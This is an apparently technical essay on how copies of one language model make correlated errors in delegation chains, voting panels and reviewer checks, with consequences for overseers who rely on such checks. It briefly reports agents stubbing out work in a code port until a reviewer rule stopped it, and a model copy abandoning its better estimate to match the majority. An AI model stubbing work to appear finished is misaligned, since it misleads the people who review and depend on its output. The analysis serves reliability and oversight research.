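Assuming that errors are independent understates the reliability of a system that needs every part to work, such as a chain in which every layer must keep the contracts line. But it overstates the reliability of a system that needs only one part to work, such as a panel in which any reviewer can stop the job.

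*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured both effects in a chain of two agents. On 6,000 tasks, one copy of a small Mistral model handed its work to another copy, and a program checked each agent's work against fixed rules. The first agent failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks and both would have succeeded on about 38%. Instead, both failed on 36.3% and both succeeded on 59.7%. Each rate is 21.6 points higher than independence predicts, because with two agents both gaps equal the covariance between their failures.

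Part of that covariance may come from the handoff, since a failure by the first agent gives the second a worse starting point. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't separate this from shared weaknesses. They also tested copies of the model that worked in parallel without seeing each other's output. In one such pair, both copies failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed, so the handoff can't explain all of the covariance.

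Association is an assumption, and it might not hold in a same-model chain. For example, a long, careful plan might make the planner less likely to lose a condition but lead the coordinator to cut more when summarising. The two layers' errors could then correlate negatively, which would reverse both inequalities. If nothing is known about how the layers' errors relate, ten layers that each avoid error on 90% of tasks could give anything from 0% to 90% error-free chains. Association raises the lower limit to 35%.

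### Chains with a checker at each layer

Many systems need every stage to work but have a backup at each stage. Suppose a chain has four layers that each err on 10% of tasks, and each layer has its own checker, which would miss an error on 20% of tasks. If all these failures are independent, each layer leaves an uncaught error on 2% of tasks, and the whole chain has no uncaught errors on 0.98⁴, or 92.2%, of tasks.

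If a layer's errors and its checker's misses have a correlation of 0.5, the uncaught rate at each layer rises from 2% to 8%. Esary and colleagues' main application covers this kind of system, so multiplying across the four stages gives a cautious estimate, provided the figure for each stage already includes the correlation between the layer and its checker. The chain is then free of uncaught errors on at least 0.92⁴, or 71.6%, of tasks. However the four stages relate to each other, the chain can't be more reliable than a single stage, at 92%, so the 92.2% estimate that assumes independence is too high.

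Majority voting follows neither rule, because the effect of correlation depends on how accurate the voters are. If three voters are each right 61% of the time, independent voters reach a wrong majority in 34% of cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues put the figure at about 37% in an illustration that uses the correlation they measured. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, independent voters reach a correct majority in 35% of cases and perfectly correlated voters in 40%, so correlation helps.

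### What this means for an overseer

Whether correlated errors are worse for the person responsible depends on how harm grows with the number of errors. If a single error spoils the job, the correlated ten-layer chain is much better, with 74% of tasks intact compared with 35% when errors are independent. If every error does the same amount of harm, the average harm is equal. If harm grows with the square of the number of errors, the correlated chain does about three times as much harm on average, because when it has any errors it has a mean of 3.8, compared with 1.5 for the independent chain.

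Rarer failures are also easier to overlook. An overseer who inspects five ten-layer chains, each on a different task, has a 0.5% chance of finding no error if the layers are independent and a 22% chance if ρ is 0.5. An overseer who finds no error could decide to stop looking.

Correlation also makes disagreement a weaker warning. When three independent reviewers each miss 20% of errors, they disagree on 48% of errors. With a ρ of 0.5, they disagree on only 24%, and all three miss another 8.8% and approve the work. A chain that only restates an instruction lacks even this signal, because nothing in the order the worker receives shows that a condition is missing.

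One advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can fix many of them. In the Bun port, one new rule for the reviewers stopped the stubbing within hours. Finding such errors takes a wide range of tasks, because repeated runs of one task share its error rate. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, differences between tasks contribute five times as much variance as chance does. In that case, spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 cuts the standard error of the estimated success rate by 68%.

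## Why copies of one model make the same mistakes

Two copies of a model that read the same text draw their answers from the same probability distribution. If the model gets a particular question wrong on 90% of tries, each copy has a 90% chance of getting it wrong, and both usually will.

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how strongly copies of one model tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. They tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 3 to 20 billion parameters, giving teams of up to 30 copies the same questions from three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first round, when the copies answered separately, the correlation between two copies' scores (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, depending on the model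 and the question set, with a mean of 0.78.

They also tested whether shared probabilities are enough to explain how the teams behaved. For each question, they estimated how often a model gave each answer, then simulated teams by drawing answers at random with those frequencies. The accuracy of the simulated teams' votes was within 0.48 percentage points of the real teams' on average. Copies that work separately therefore behave like independent draws from one distribution. As in the earlier calculations, their errors correlate because the error rate varies between questions. If a model were equally likely to err on every question, its copies would have a ρ of zero, even with identical weights.

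The error correlation ρ also reflects how difficult the tasks are. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) describes a test in which copies of a model had to work out what their teammates were thinking. Based only on differences in difficulty and in the models' overall accuracy, joint errors would be expected 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as if errors were independent. Some of the cases that copies got wrong together would probably be hard for other models too, so a high ρ between copies doesn't show how much a different model would help.

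### The effective number

The formula for the variance of a sum also gives the value of extra copies when someone averages their answers. The average of N answers has the variance of the sum divided by N², which is σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. An average of M independent answers would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number, the number of independent agents that would reduce error as much as the N correlated ones:

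N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965). As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and stops there.

| ρ | 5 copies | 10 copies | 30 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.78 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 0.87 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.15 |

At the mean correlation Fortuna and Bertalanič found, 30 copies are equivalent to 1.27 independent ones. Voting barely helped their teams. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy and a vote among 30 copies were each right 34.3% of the time. At least one of the 30 copies had the right answer on 54.4% of the problems, but the right answer often lost the vote.

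Errors in a restating chain add up instead of averaging out. If each of n layers has a typical error of σ, the typical total error is nσ divided by the square root of the effective number of layers. Ten layers whose errors have a correlation ρ of 0.78 have an effective number of 1.25, so their typical total error is about 9σ.

### Errors with a direction

Scoring answers as right or wrong doesn't show whether two copies made the same mistake. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B gave an average of 6.2 different answers per problem, so many copies that failed on the same problem must have given different wrong answers. The correlation of correctness can therefore overstate how closely the errors agree in direction, which is what matters for signed errors in a chain.

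Estimation problems provide better evidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave ten of the models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for the rough size of a quantity. They scored errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high counts as +2, and capped the scores at ±3. The correlation between two copies' signed errors ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across the models, with a mean of 0.87 (calculated). Task-specific bias made up about 87% of the mean squared error, and sampling noise the rest. Averaging the estimates of five copies reduced the mean absolute error by only about 6%.

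One problem asked how long a line all the people in Australia would make if they joined hands. The reference answer is about 46 million metres. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B multiplied the population by a person's arm span, which is a sensible method. But four of them then answered between 2.5 and 4 million metres, about a tenth of the product they had just calculated. The fifth answered 25 million.

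The direction of the bias varied from problem to problem. Qwen3-8B had a mean error of −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, but it had the highest correlation, at 0.95. The planner in the earlier table has the same pattern.

Some of the measured bias comes from the answer key, because a wrong reference answer makes every copy look biased in the same direction. On 27% of the problems, the reference answer differed from the models' median estimate by more than a factor of 1,000, and Fortuna and Bertalanič treat these references as implausible. On the remaining 385 problems, task-specific bias still made up 82% of the squared error, so the answer key explains little of the result.

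If errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.87 between every pair of layers, the chain's total error would grow almost linearly with the number of layers. But correlations may differ between Fermi estimates and chains, because each Fermi estimate answers the same question independently, while a layer in a chain reads text that earlier layers have already altered.

### Temperature and reasoning

Temperature controls how random a model's outputs are. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, ρ fell from 0.92 to 0.75 on GSM-Hard and from 0.98 to 0.87 on a set of hard multiple-choice questions. A vote among 30 copies was about as accurate as before, because most of the extra variety was new wrong answers. On the Fermi problems, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models increased the spread between copies by 30% to 70%, but ρ stayed between 0.83 and 0.98.

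A higher temperature lowers the correlation between the copies' errors (ρ) mainly by adding noise around the same bias. In a chain, that noise would increase the total error.

Reasoning before answering seems to help more. Although the models were prompted to answer first and explain afterwards, two of the 13 always reason first. Their mean ρ was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others. They were also the two most accurate models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of their lower ρ.

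The answer-first format produced some of the errors. On a problem about heating a house with logs, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B answered 6 and then worked out the correct answer, 4, in its explanation. When copies could revise their answers after seeing their own and their teammates' explanations, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34% to about 62%. The gain was almost the same with one teammate as with 29, which suggests that much of it came from reasoning before answering again. Agents normally reason before they act, so 0.78 is probably too high for them.

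Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide an independent estimate in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*. They had models reason step by step through GSM8K problems before answering, with up to 32 attempts at each problem. Three of their models were also in the answer-first experiments.

| Model | ρ, answer first (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | ρ, reasoning first (Yu and colleagues) | Effective number of 32 reasoning-first attempts |
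|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

The answer-first figures are averages over five question sets at a temperature of 0.4, and the reasoning-first figures are for GSM8K alone at 0.7, so reasoning doesn't account for the whole difference. Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B in its thinking mode, which produces a long chain of reasoning before the answer. Its ρ was 0.33 over four attempts and 0.38 over 32, so the 32 attempts were equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones.

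Their results also support the beta distribution used in the earlier calculations. If Qwen2.5-7B's attempts were independent, a majority vote of 32 would be right on practically every problem, but it was right on only 81.9%. A beta distribution fitted to the same data came within 1.5 points of the actual result for all three models in the table. They also fitted it to four attempts on half of the problems and used it to predict the vote on the other half. Those predictions were off by 3.3 to 4.8 points, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 18 to 24.

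All these models are small, and a low ρ on school mathematics may not carry over to the work that agents do. GPT-6 Astra's results on the 507 business tasks described earlier imply a ρ of about 0.87 (calculated assuming a beta distribution). So even a far stronger model can fail on mostly the same tasks each time.

### What training contributes

A model learns facts from its training text, along with common misconceptions and the usual readings of ambiguous phrases, and every copy of the model shares them. Later training teaches the model which kinds of answers people prefer, which can narrow the range of answers it gives.

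Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Each question offered one right and one wrong answer. After only its initial training on large amounts of text, Llama 3.1 8B had a ρ of 0.36 and answered only 58.7% of questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

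To isolate the effect of preference tuning, the researchers used Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The early version had learned only from example answers. The next had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer of two. DPO raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80 in the model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion. A final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, raised ρ to 0.83 in the smaller model, a change within the margin of error.

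A second comparison, based on Llama 3 8B, showed an even larger rise in ρ, from 0.18 to 0.64. But the model was right only 54.3% of the time before DPO, and a model close to guessing has a low ρ because its errors are mostly random.

Tuning can raise ρ while also improving accuracy, which rose from 67.9% to 78.1% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Suppose a model picks the wrong option on 40% of its tries at some question. After tuning, it might pick that option almost never or almost always. In the second case, nearly all copies make a mistake that only some made before, so another copy is much less likely to get the question right by chance.

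Comparing versions of one model shows that preference tuning with DPO raises ρ. Begin and colleagues call preference tuning the primary cause of the correlation and temperature a contributor, but their own figures make that ranking doubtful. Lowering the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.0 to 0.3 raised ρ from 0.54 to 0.85, at least as large a change as DPO made in Tulu 3.

The main experiment was a simulated prediction market, in which agents bet on answers and the price served as the group's forecast. The effective number of agents rose from 1.41 with 5 copies of Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 with 40. At every size, the market was right 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. Agents could see the current price, which may have pulled their answers together, but separate runs without a market still gave a correlation (ρ) of 0.59.

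Two things limit how far these figures generalise. Across four model families, copies of one model had an average ρ of 0.68, but pairs of different models still had 0.40, so part of what copies share isn't specific to their weights. The correlation also depends on the questions. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) shows much stronger correlations between agents on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA than on three question sets that test reasoning and harder knowledge.

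### Prompts and inherited text

The planner and coordinator in a chain have different roles and so read different prompts, which can change which mistakes a model makes. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, and ρ fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Yu and colleagues used eight prompt templates per task, with different instructions such as to use algebra or to estimate. This reduced ρ in 55 of 60 combinations of model and question set, by 16% on average. Most of the correlation remained in both experiments, though the prompts for a planner and a coordinator may differ more than these did.

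Reading the same material makes agents' errors more correlated. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) analyzes what happens when several agents take information from one source. All of them repeat the source's errors, and copies of one model also share some of their errors in reading it. Using more copies or more varied prompts can average out the remaining reading errors, but it can't reduce the source's errors or the reading errors that the copies share.

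An agent can also pick up a mistake from another agent's work. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) considers an agent that writes tests for software another agent built. If the builder misunderstood the specification and the tester reads the builder's code or explanation, the tests may confirm the misunderstanding. The paper suggests that if the same model does both jobs, the two agents' errors may remain partly correlated even if the tester never sees the builder's work, but it leaves this question to experiments.

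In the problem about Australia, the copy with the best estimate saw the other estimates and divided its own product by ten to match the majority, although the prompt said that consensus wasn't the goal. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* reports that agents linked in a chain often succeeded or failed together more than agents that worked separately.

Such results mix two effects that a calculation for a chain has to separate. The first is that a mistake in the message can survive from one layer to the next. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) tested this with pipelines in which each stage saw only the previous stage's output. A single fault planted at the first stage left three of the four models with 23% to 37% of their usual accuracy and the fourth with 67%. The second effect is that inherited text can lead the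 next layer to make a further error. If we score each layer against the text it received, an inherited fault counts once, at the layer that made it, and inherited text raises ρ only if it leads to a further error.

A model's errors can lead it to make more errors later in a long run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model made more errors when its earlier errors were still in its context, and did better when the researchers cut the context down to the most recent turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises this finding and adds that thinking mode removes the effect. A subagent that starts with only a short brief gets little of the earlier history, so it is less exposed to the effect than a fork, which inherits the context.

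### Copies working on different subtasks

All the figures for ρ so far come from copies answering the same question. When a coordinator splits a job, each worker gets a different question, so we need to know whether a failure on one subtask makes a failure on another more likely.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model's errors on different questions tend to occur together, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of 12 runs, one model answered the same set of questions 30 to 100 times, with a separate seed (the number that determines the random draws) for every answer. Ali kept the questions that the model got right 5% to 95% of the time and calculated the correlation between every pair across the repeated passes. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting correlation matrix measures how strongly some group of questions goes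 right or wrong together, and in all 12 runs it was no larger than chance would produce.

Groups did appear when the questions in a pass had something in common, such as a random seed. In one run where they all had the same seed, the largest eigenvalue was 10.0, while chance alone gives at most about 2.7. The identical random numbers made the model favour the same answer letter on every question, so in a pass where that letter was B, the questions whose correct answer was B tended to be answered correctly together.

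In two other runs, each pass put the same five example questions and answers before every question. Llama-3-8B copied the examples' answer letters, which again made its answers correlated across questions. Qwen2.5-7B didn't copy the letters, but passes that shared an example still agreed more than passes that didn't. A coordinator that pastes the same examples into every worker's brief could create the same kind of correlation.

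The test would probably miss a small group of related subtasks. In simulations, it always detected a weak influence on 173 questions, with a correlation of only about 0.025 between their scores. When an influence affected just nine questions, the test detected it at most a quarter of the time, even when it was four times as strong by Ali's measure.

Ali's test also can't detect one kind of shared error. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of treating only signed PDFs as contracts, and two copies clean up different drives. Each copy's choice is random and independent, so learning that the first has deleted unsigned drafts doesn't change the 60% chance for the second. The test would correctly find no link between their errors. If the model always made this mistake, the test would exclude the relevant questions, because it drops any that the model almost always gets wrong.

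The manager, however, doesn't know about the misreading. Across many jobs, both drives are at high risk when contracts come in forms that the model misreads, and at low risk otherwise, so the two workers' errors are correlated even though their random draws are independent. Ali's result is a good reason to assume that the random draws of workers on different subtasks are independent, but the workers may still share a misconception.

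### Where a high correlation is a reasonable assumption

A chain that restates one instruction most closely resembles the same-question experiments, because every layer interprets the same request. But the roles differ, the wording changes on the way down, and none of these experiments scored each layer of a restating chain against the text it received. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that the correlation may depend on depth and message format, although it uses a single value for simplicity.

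For such a chain, a ρ between 0.3 and 0.8 seems a reasonable guess. The low end reflects models that reason before answering, with some allowance for different roles. The high end reflects the estimation problems and the repeated attempts by GPT-6 Astra. If the correlation is the same for every pair of layers, ten layers have a typical error of 6.1σ at ρ = 0.3 and 9.1σ at ρ = 0.8, compared with 3.2σ if their errors are independent. How well the correlation holds over many layers depends on how repeated rewriting changes the text.

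For a job split into unrelated subtasks, an error correlation near zero is more reasonable if the workers have separate seeds and their briefs don't share examples. A constant bias would still add up across the workers.

Most real splits fall between these cases because the subtasks share conditions, so it makes sense to use different correlations for different errors. In the storage example, mistyped folder names are probably close to independent between the two drives. But both workers read the same line about contracts, so the high correlation from the same-question experiments is the better starting point for errors in interpreting that line.

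## What happens to a message passed repeatedly through one model

The linear growth law assumes that the model has the same bias at every layer. But when a chain restates an instruction, each layer changes the text that the next one receives, so its bias can change along the chain. If a model tends towards moderately forceful wording, it may soften a very forceful instruction a lot at first, then less and less as the text approaches that level. The model's default is the content or style towards which repeated rewriting pulls a text.

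### A pull towards the default

Suppose we can score a message for forcefulness, and x is the score of the text that a layer receives. The layer moves the score a fraction k of the way to the default, d, and adds some random noise, so it passes on

x + k(d − x) + noise

The remaining distance to the default shrinks by a factor of 1 − k at every layer. After n layers, the message has on average covered this share of the original distance:

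1 − (1 − k)ⁿ

For example, with a default of 50 on a 100-point scale and a k of 0.1, an instruction that starts at 80 falls on average to 77 after one layer, 67.7 after five and 60.5 after ten. One that starts at 20 rises to 39.5 after ten layers. The gap between the two instructions shrinks from 60 points to 21, while their average stays at 50.

The next table compares this chain with the two growth laws from earlier. It assumes that messages start a typical distance of 10 points from the default, some above and some below, and that each layer adds 1 point of noise. In the constant-bias column, every layer repeats the bias of the first. In the last column, the errors are the same size at each layer but independent.

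| Layers | Share of the distance covered | Typical error, pull to default | Typical error, constant bias | Typical error, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 41% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 65% | 6.9 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 9.1 | 20.5 | 6.3 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10.3 | 100.5 | 14.1 |

The error grows almost linearly over the first few layers and then levels off. By then, most of the differences between messages are gone. At 100 layers the typical error is smaller than it would be with independent errors, but the output is the default plus some noise and would be about the same whatever the manager had asked for.

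The total error levels off because the layers' errors shrink, not because they become less correlated. Without noise, each layer's error on a task is proportional to the message's starting distance from the default, so ρ between any two layers is exactly 1. The total would grow linearly only if the errors kept both their direction and their size.

The pull also limits the noise. With k at 0.1, if one layer pushes the text 5 points too high, the next layer removes half a point of that error. Accumulated noise therefore never exceeds about 2.3 times the noise of a single layer, whereas without the pull it would grow as √n.

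When k is 0.3, a message moves halfway to the default in two layers, but when k is 0.01, it takes 69. k can also differ between parts of a message in the same chain, since there are many ways to express urgency but only one way to spell a name.

### The theory of chained learners

The theory behind this model comes from research on iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain learns from the previous learner's output, as generations do with a language. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and updates these probabilities when it sees data. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of Bayesian learners, each producing data for the next, converges to the learners' prior.

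Suppose one learner's hypothesis is distributed according to the prior. The data it produces then occur exactly as often as the next learner's prior implies. If that learner updates correctly and draws its hypothesis at random from the updated probabilities, its hypothesis also follows the prior, so the chain leaves this distribution unchanged. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, it approaches this distribution from any starting point, and the original message is eventually lost.

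The pull-to-default model is a special case. Let the hypotheses be numbers and the prior a bell curve centred on d with variance τ². Each learner sees m examples, which scatter around the previous learner's number with variance ω². Bayes' rule then moves the learner's estimate from the average of the examples towards d by the fraction

k = 1/(1 + mτ²/ω²)

If the two variances are equal, nine examples give a k of 0.1 and 99 examples give 0.01. *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (2015), which models how pronunciation shifts between generations, shows that in the long run the mean of such a chain converges to the prior mean and the variance levels off.

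The formula also shows how a chain could keep its message. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves that the original language can survive indefinitely if each generation trains slightly longer than the last, which steadily reduces k. A delegation chain lacks this safeguard when each agent writes a shorter brief than the one it received.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes an experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which human participants learned how one quantity depended on another and passed examples on. Within one to four generations, the chains settled on a straight line with a positive slope, whatever relationship the first participants had seen.

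The learners have to infer something from a limited sample, whereas an agent in a chain of prompts has the whole instruction and can copy it. The phrase "less than 90 days" leaves nothing for a prior to fill in, so in the formula ω² is zero, which makes k zero too. "Significantly" leaves room for interpretation, so the theory gives a reason to expect a pull toward the prior.

The theorem also requires every learner to have the same prior and to apply Bayes' rule correctly. Copies of one model plausibly meet the first condition, but *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) states that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Similar dynamics may occur anyway. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites later work that found them in learners that don't use Bayes' rule, because imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction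 is enough to cause them. Either way, the theory doesn't determine how large k is in a chain of prompts.

### Early experiments with language models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts down chains of 50 copies of one model. They used 20 starting texts, including scientific abstracts, and ran each one five times with each of six models. Every copy in a chain had the same task, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

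For each property, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score. A slope of 1 means the original differences between texts persist for all 50 steps, and a slope of 0 means every text ends with the same expected score. If the slope s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point, which they call an attractor. They define its strength as 1 − s when s isn't negative.

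In the pull-to-default model, s is (1 − k)⁵⁰, so a strength of 0.5 corresponds to a k of only 1.4% per step, and a strength of 0.99 to 8.8%. Someone who examined a single rewrite could easily miss a pull this weak.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but even a slope slightly below 1 qualifies, so the differences in strength are more informative. The pull was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity quickly fell to near zero, while rephrasing left the spread of positivity scores mostly intact. In tests on Llama 3 8B, a higher temperature strengthened the pull for the two more constrained tasks, perhaps because it let the model deviate more from the text.

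Repeated passes do not always move texts toward a single default. With the two Llama models, positivity scores ended up in two separate clusters, whereas one fixed point with ordinary noise would produce one. Results after the first step could also be a poor guide to later ones. When the task was to take inspiration from the previous text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama 3 8B's were much less toxic after nine.

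These models are now old, and the texts were stories and abstracts rather than work orders. Still, the ranking of the tasks probably carries over to delegation. Restating an order is like rephrasing, but developing a rough goal into a plan gives an agent more freedom, so we should expect a stronger pull there.

### Twenty edits with GPT 5.4

Laban and colleagues took many more measurements, on newer models, in their edit-and-reverse experiment. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, with 310 working environments built around real documents. In one example, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into a file for each type of expense, and a fresh session merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would recover the original. The main experiment chained ten such round trips, or 20 interactions.

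Each field has a program that breaks the document into parts and compares them with the original. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

Unlike the agents in a restating chain, every session also gets a new, correct instruction from outside, so only the document can deteriorate.

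The 19 models lost an average of about 50% of the content by the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least, at 19.1 points out of 100, and GPT 5.4 lost 28.5. The table compares GPT 5.4's losses with four growth laws. The square-root, constant-proportion and linear columns start from its loss in the first round trip. The last column is a pull-to-default curve fitted to the losses at 10 and 20 interactions.

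| Interactions | Measured loss | Square root | Constant proportion | Linear | Fitted pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 20.6 | 12.7 | 25.4 | 28.5 | 20.6 |
| 20 | 28.5 | 18.0 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 28.5 |

The loss nearly doubled between 2 and 4 interactions, close to linear growth. Between 10 and 20 interactions it rose by a factor of 1.38, slightly less than the 1.41 that square-root growth would give. The constant-proportion curve, in which the message loses 5.7% of what remains on every round trip, is also much too steep.

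In the fitted curve, each round trip moves the document 17% of the remaining way towards a version 33.4 points worse than the original. The curve comes within one point of all ten measurements. But Laban and colleagues also ran some models for 100 interactions, and GPT 5.4's loss grew from 27.1 points after 20 interactions to 41.3 after 100, well above the curve's limit of 33.4. The close fit over the first 20 interactions is therefore poor evidence that the documents were approaching a default version.

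### Why the curve can't identify ρ

The DELEGATE-52 curve shows average damage, which adds up in the same way at any correlation, so a curve between the square-root and linear laws would not indicate moderate correlation. Those laws describe signed errors, which can cancel.

The slowdown doesn't determine ρ either. Like the falling rate of critical failures, it could come from repeated edits or from damage concentrated in some documents. It could also arise because lost sections can't be lost again. Critical failures account for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss, so most individual documents don't follow the smooth average.

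Reversing each edit can also hide the kind of error that copies of one model are likely to share. If a model converts dollars to euros at the wrong rate and a second copy converts them back at the same wrong rate, the original amounts return and the score is perfect. In a real chain, the next agent would use the wrong euro amounts.

Estimating ρ would require measuring each document's loss at every round trip and comparing the losses across many documents. A single round trip isn't enough even to predict the average loss. After one round trip, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same, at 91.5 and 91.1, but GPT 5 ended at 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 at 64.1.

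### How far the losses generalise

The size of the loss depends heavily on the set-up. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 59.9 with documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing irrelevant files from the model's context raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it tools to run code and edit files lowered the score to 68.3, although Laban and colleagues used only a basic agent program.

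After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft clarified its claims in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The note describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, not a measure of task success or user satisfaction. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, but at less than 1% on average for Python code. It also says production systems can reduce the loss with verification loops and specialised tools, which is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much they help.

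The figures will also date quickly. GPT 4o had a final score of 14.7, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, had 71.5. Newer models may well do better, so 28.5 points is best treated as one model's result on a hard test.

### When a strong model copies

Zeng found far less damage in chains that only had to pass a message on. Each message was a brief containing twelve facts, such as names, deadlines and prohibitions, and every agent had to reissue the whole brief after seeing only the previous agent's version. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six handoffs in each of the five message formats Zeng tested. All of them survived in ordinary prose when the agents were also told to convey every fact and copy numbers and names exactly.

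When each agent first had to explain which part of the brief was most urgent, the share of facts that survived changed by less than two percentage points. However, the agents still had to reissue the complete brief afterwards, and a program removed the analysis before the next agent saw the message.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters did much worse, keeping 61% to 82% of the facts depending on the format. Its losses didn't accumulate at a constant rate either. When it wrote the brief in JSON, a format with labelled fields, it lost 20% of the facts in the first handoff but only another 4.7 points over the next five. When it wrote in prose with the instruction to be exact, it lost 3.8% at first and another 14.5 points over the next five. A model can be bad at converting a message into a new format but good at copying it afterwards, or the reverse.

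The earlier test, in which planted wrong names survived in 83% to 100% of chains, also used this weak model. In matching chains without a planted error, the correct name survived in 86% to 100%. The model copied right and wrong names about equally well, so there is little sign that it favored either. The wrong name also did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. An error already in the message can therefore persist without a shared bias, since an unbiased model that copies well would also pass it on.

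### When each layer transforms the message

Zeng contrasts these results with a much worse one from *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), which tested GPT-4.1 mini on 200 exam-style questions with four options each. A single agent that read the question got 90.7% right. In the chains, the first agent wrote an analysis without giving an answer, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. The last agent had to choose an option.

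| Agents in the chain | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

With five agents, the chain did no better than guessing (25%). But almost three quarters of the fall in accuracy came from adding the second agent, and adding a third made no clear difference. It's more likely that the first agent's analysis often left out something the last agent needed, such as the exact wording of the options, than that every layer lost a little information.

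The message format also made a large difference here. On a subset of 50 questions, a three-agent chain got 58.1% right when the agents wrote free prose and 75.2% right when they passed on a structured message built around the probability of each answer. The structured message drops nearly everything about the question but keeps these probabilities, which the final choice depends on.

Ao and colleagues also prove a general limit. If no new information enters along the way, a chain can't beat an ideal decision maker who sees everything the chain started with, because each handoff can only preserve or lose information. A real model isn't an ideal decision maker, so a second agent can still help by reasoning better about the same material, but it can't recover a contracts exception that the first agent left out.

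Zeng explains the gap between the two studies by proposing that information collapses when agents transform the content or when the model is weak, and otherwise mostly survives. Comparing the studies can't establish this alone, because they also used different models, material and scoring. DELEGATE-52 offers some support from within a single test, where edits that restructured a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were significantly harder for GPT 5.2 than local edits.

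An existing error can also become harder to find as agents transform the message. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted 346 false statements at the start of a four-agent pipeline for financial analysis. Later agents turned the false figures into calculations, then into prose, and finally into conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth. A conclusion drawn from a wrong figure may not contain that figure, which makes the error harder to check against the source.

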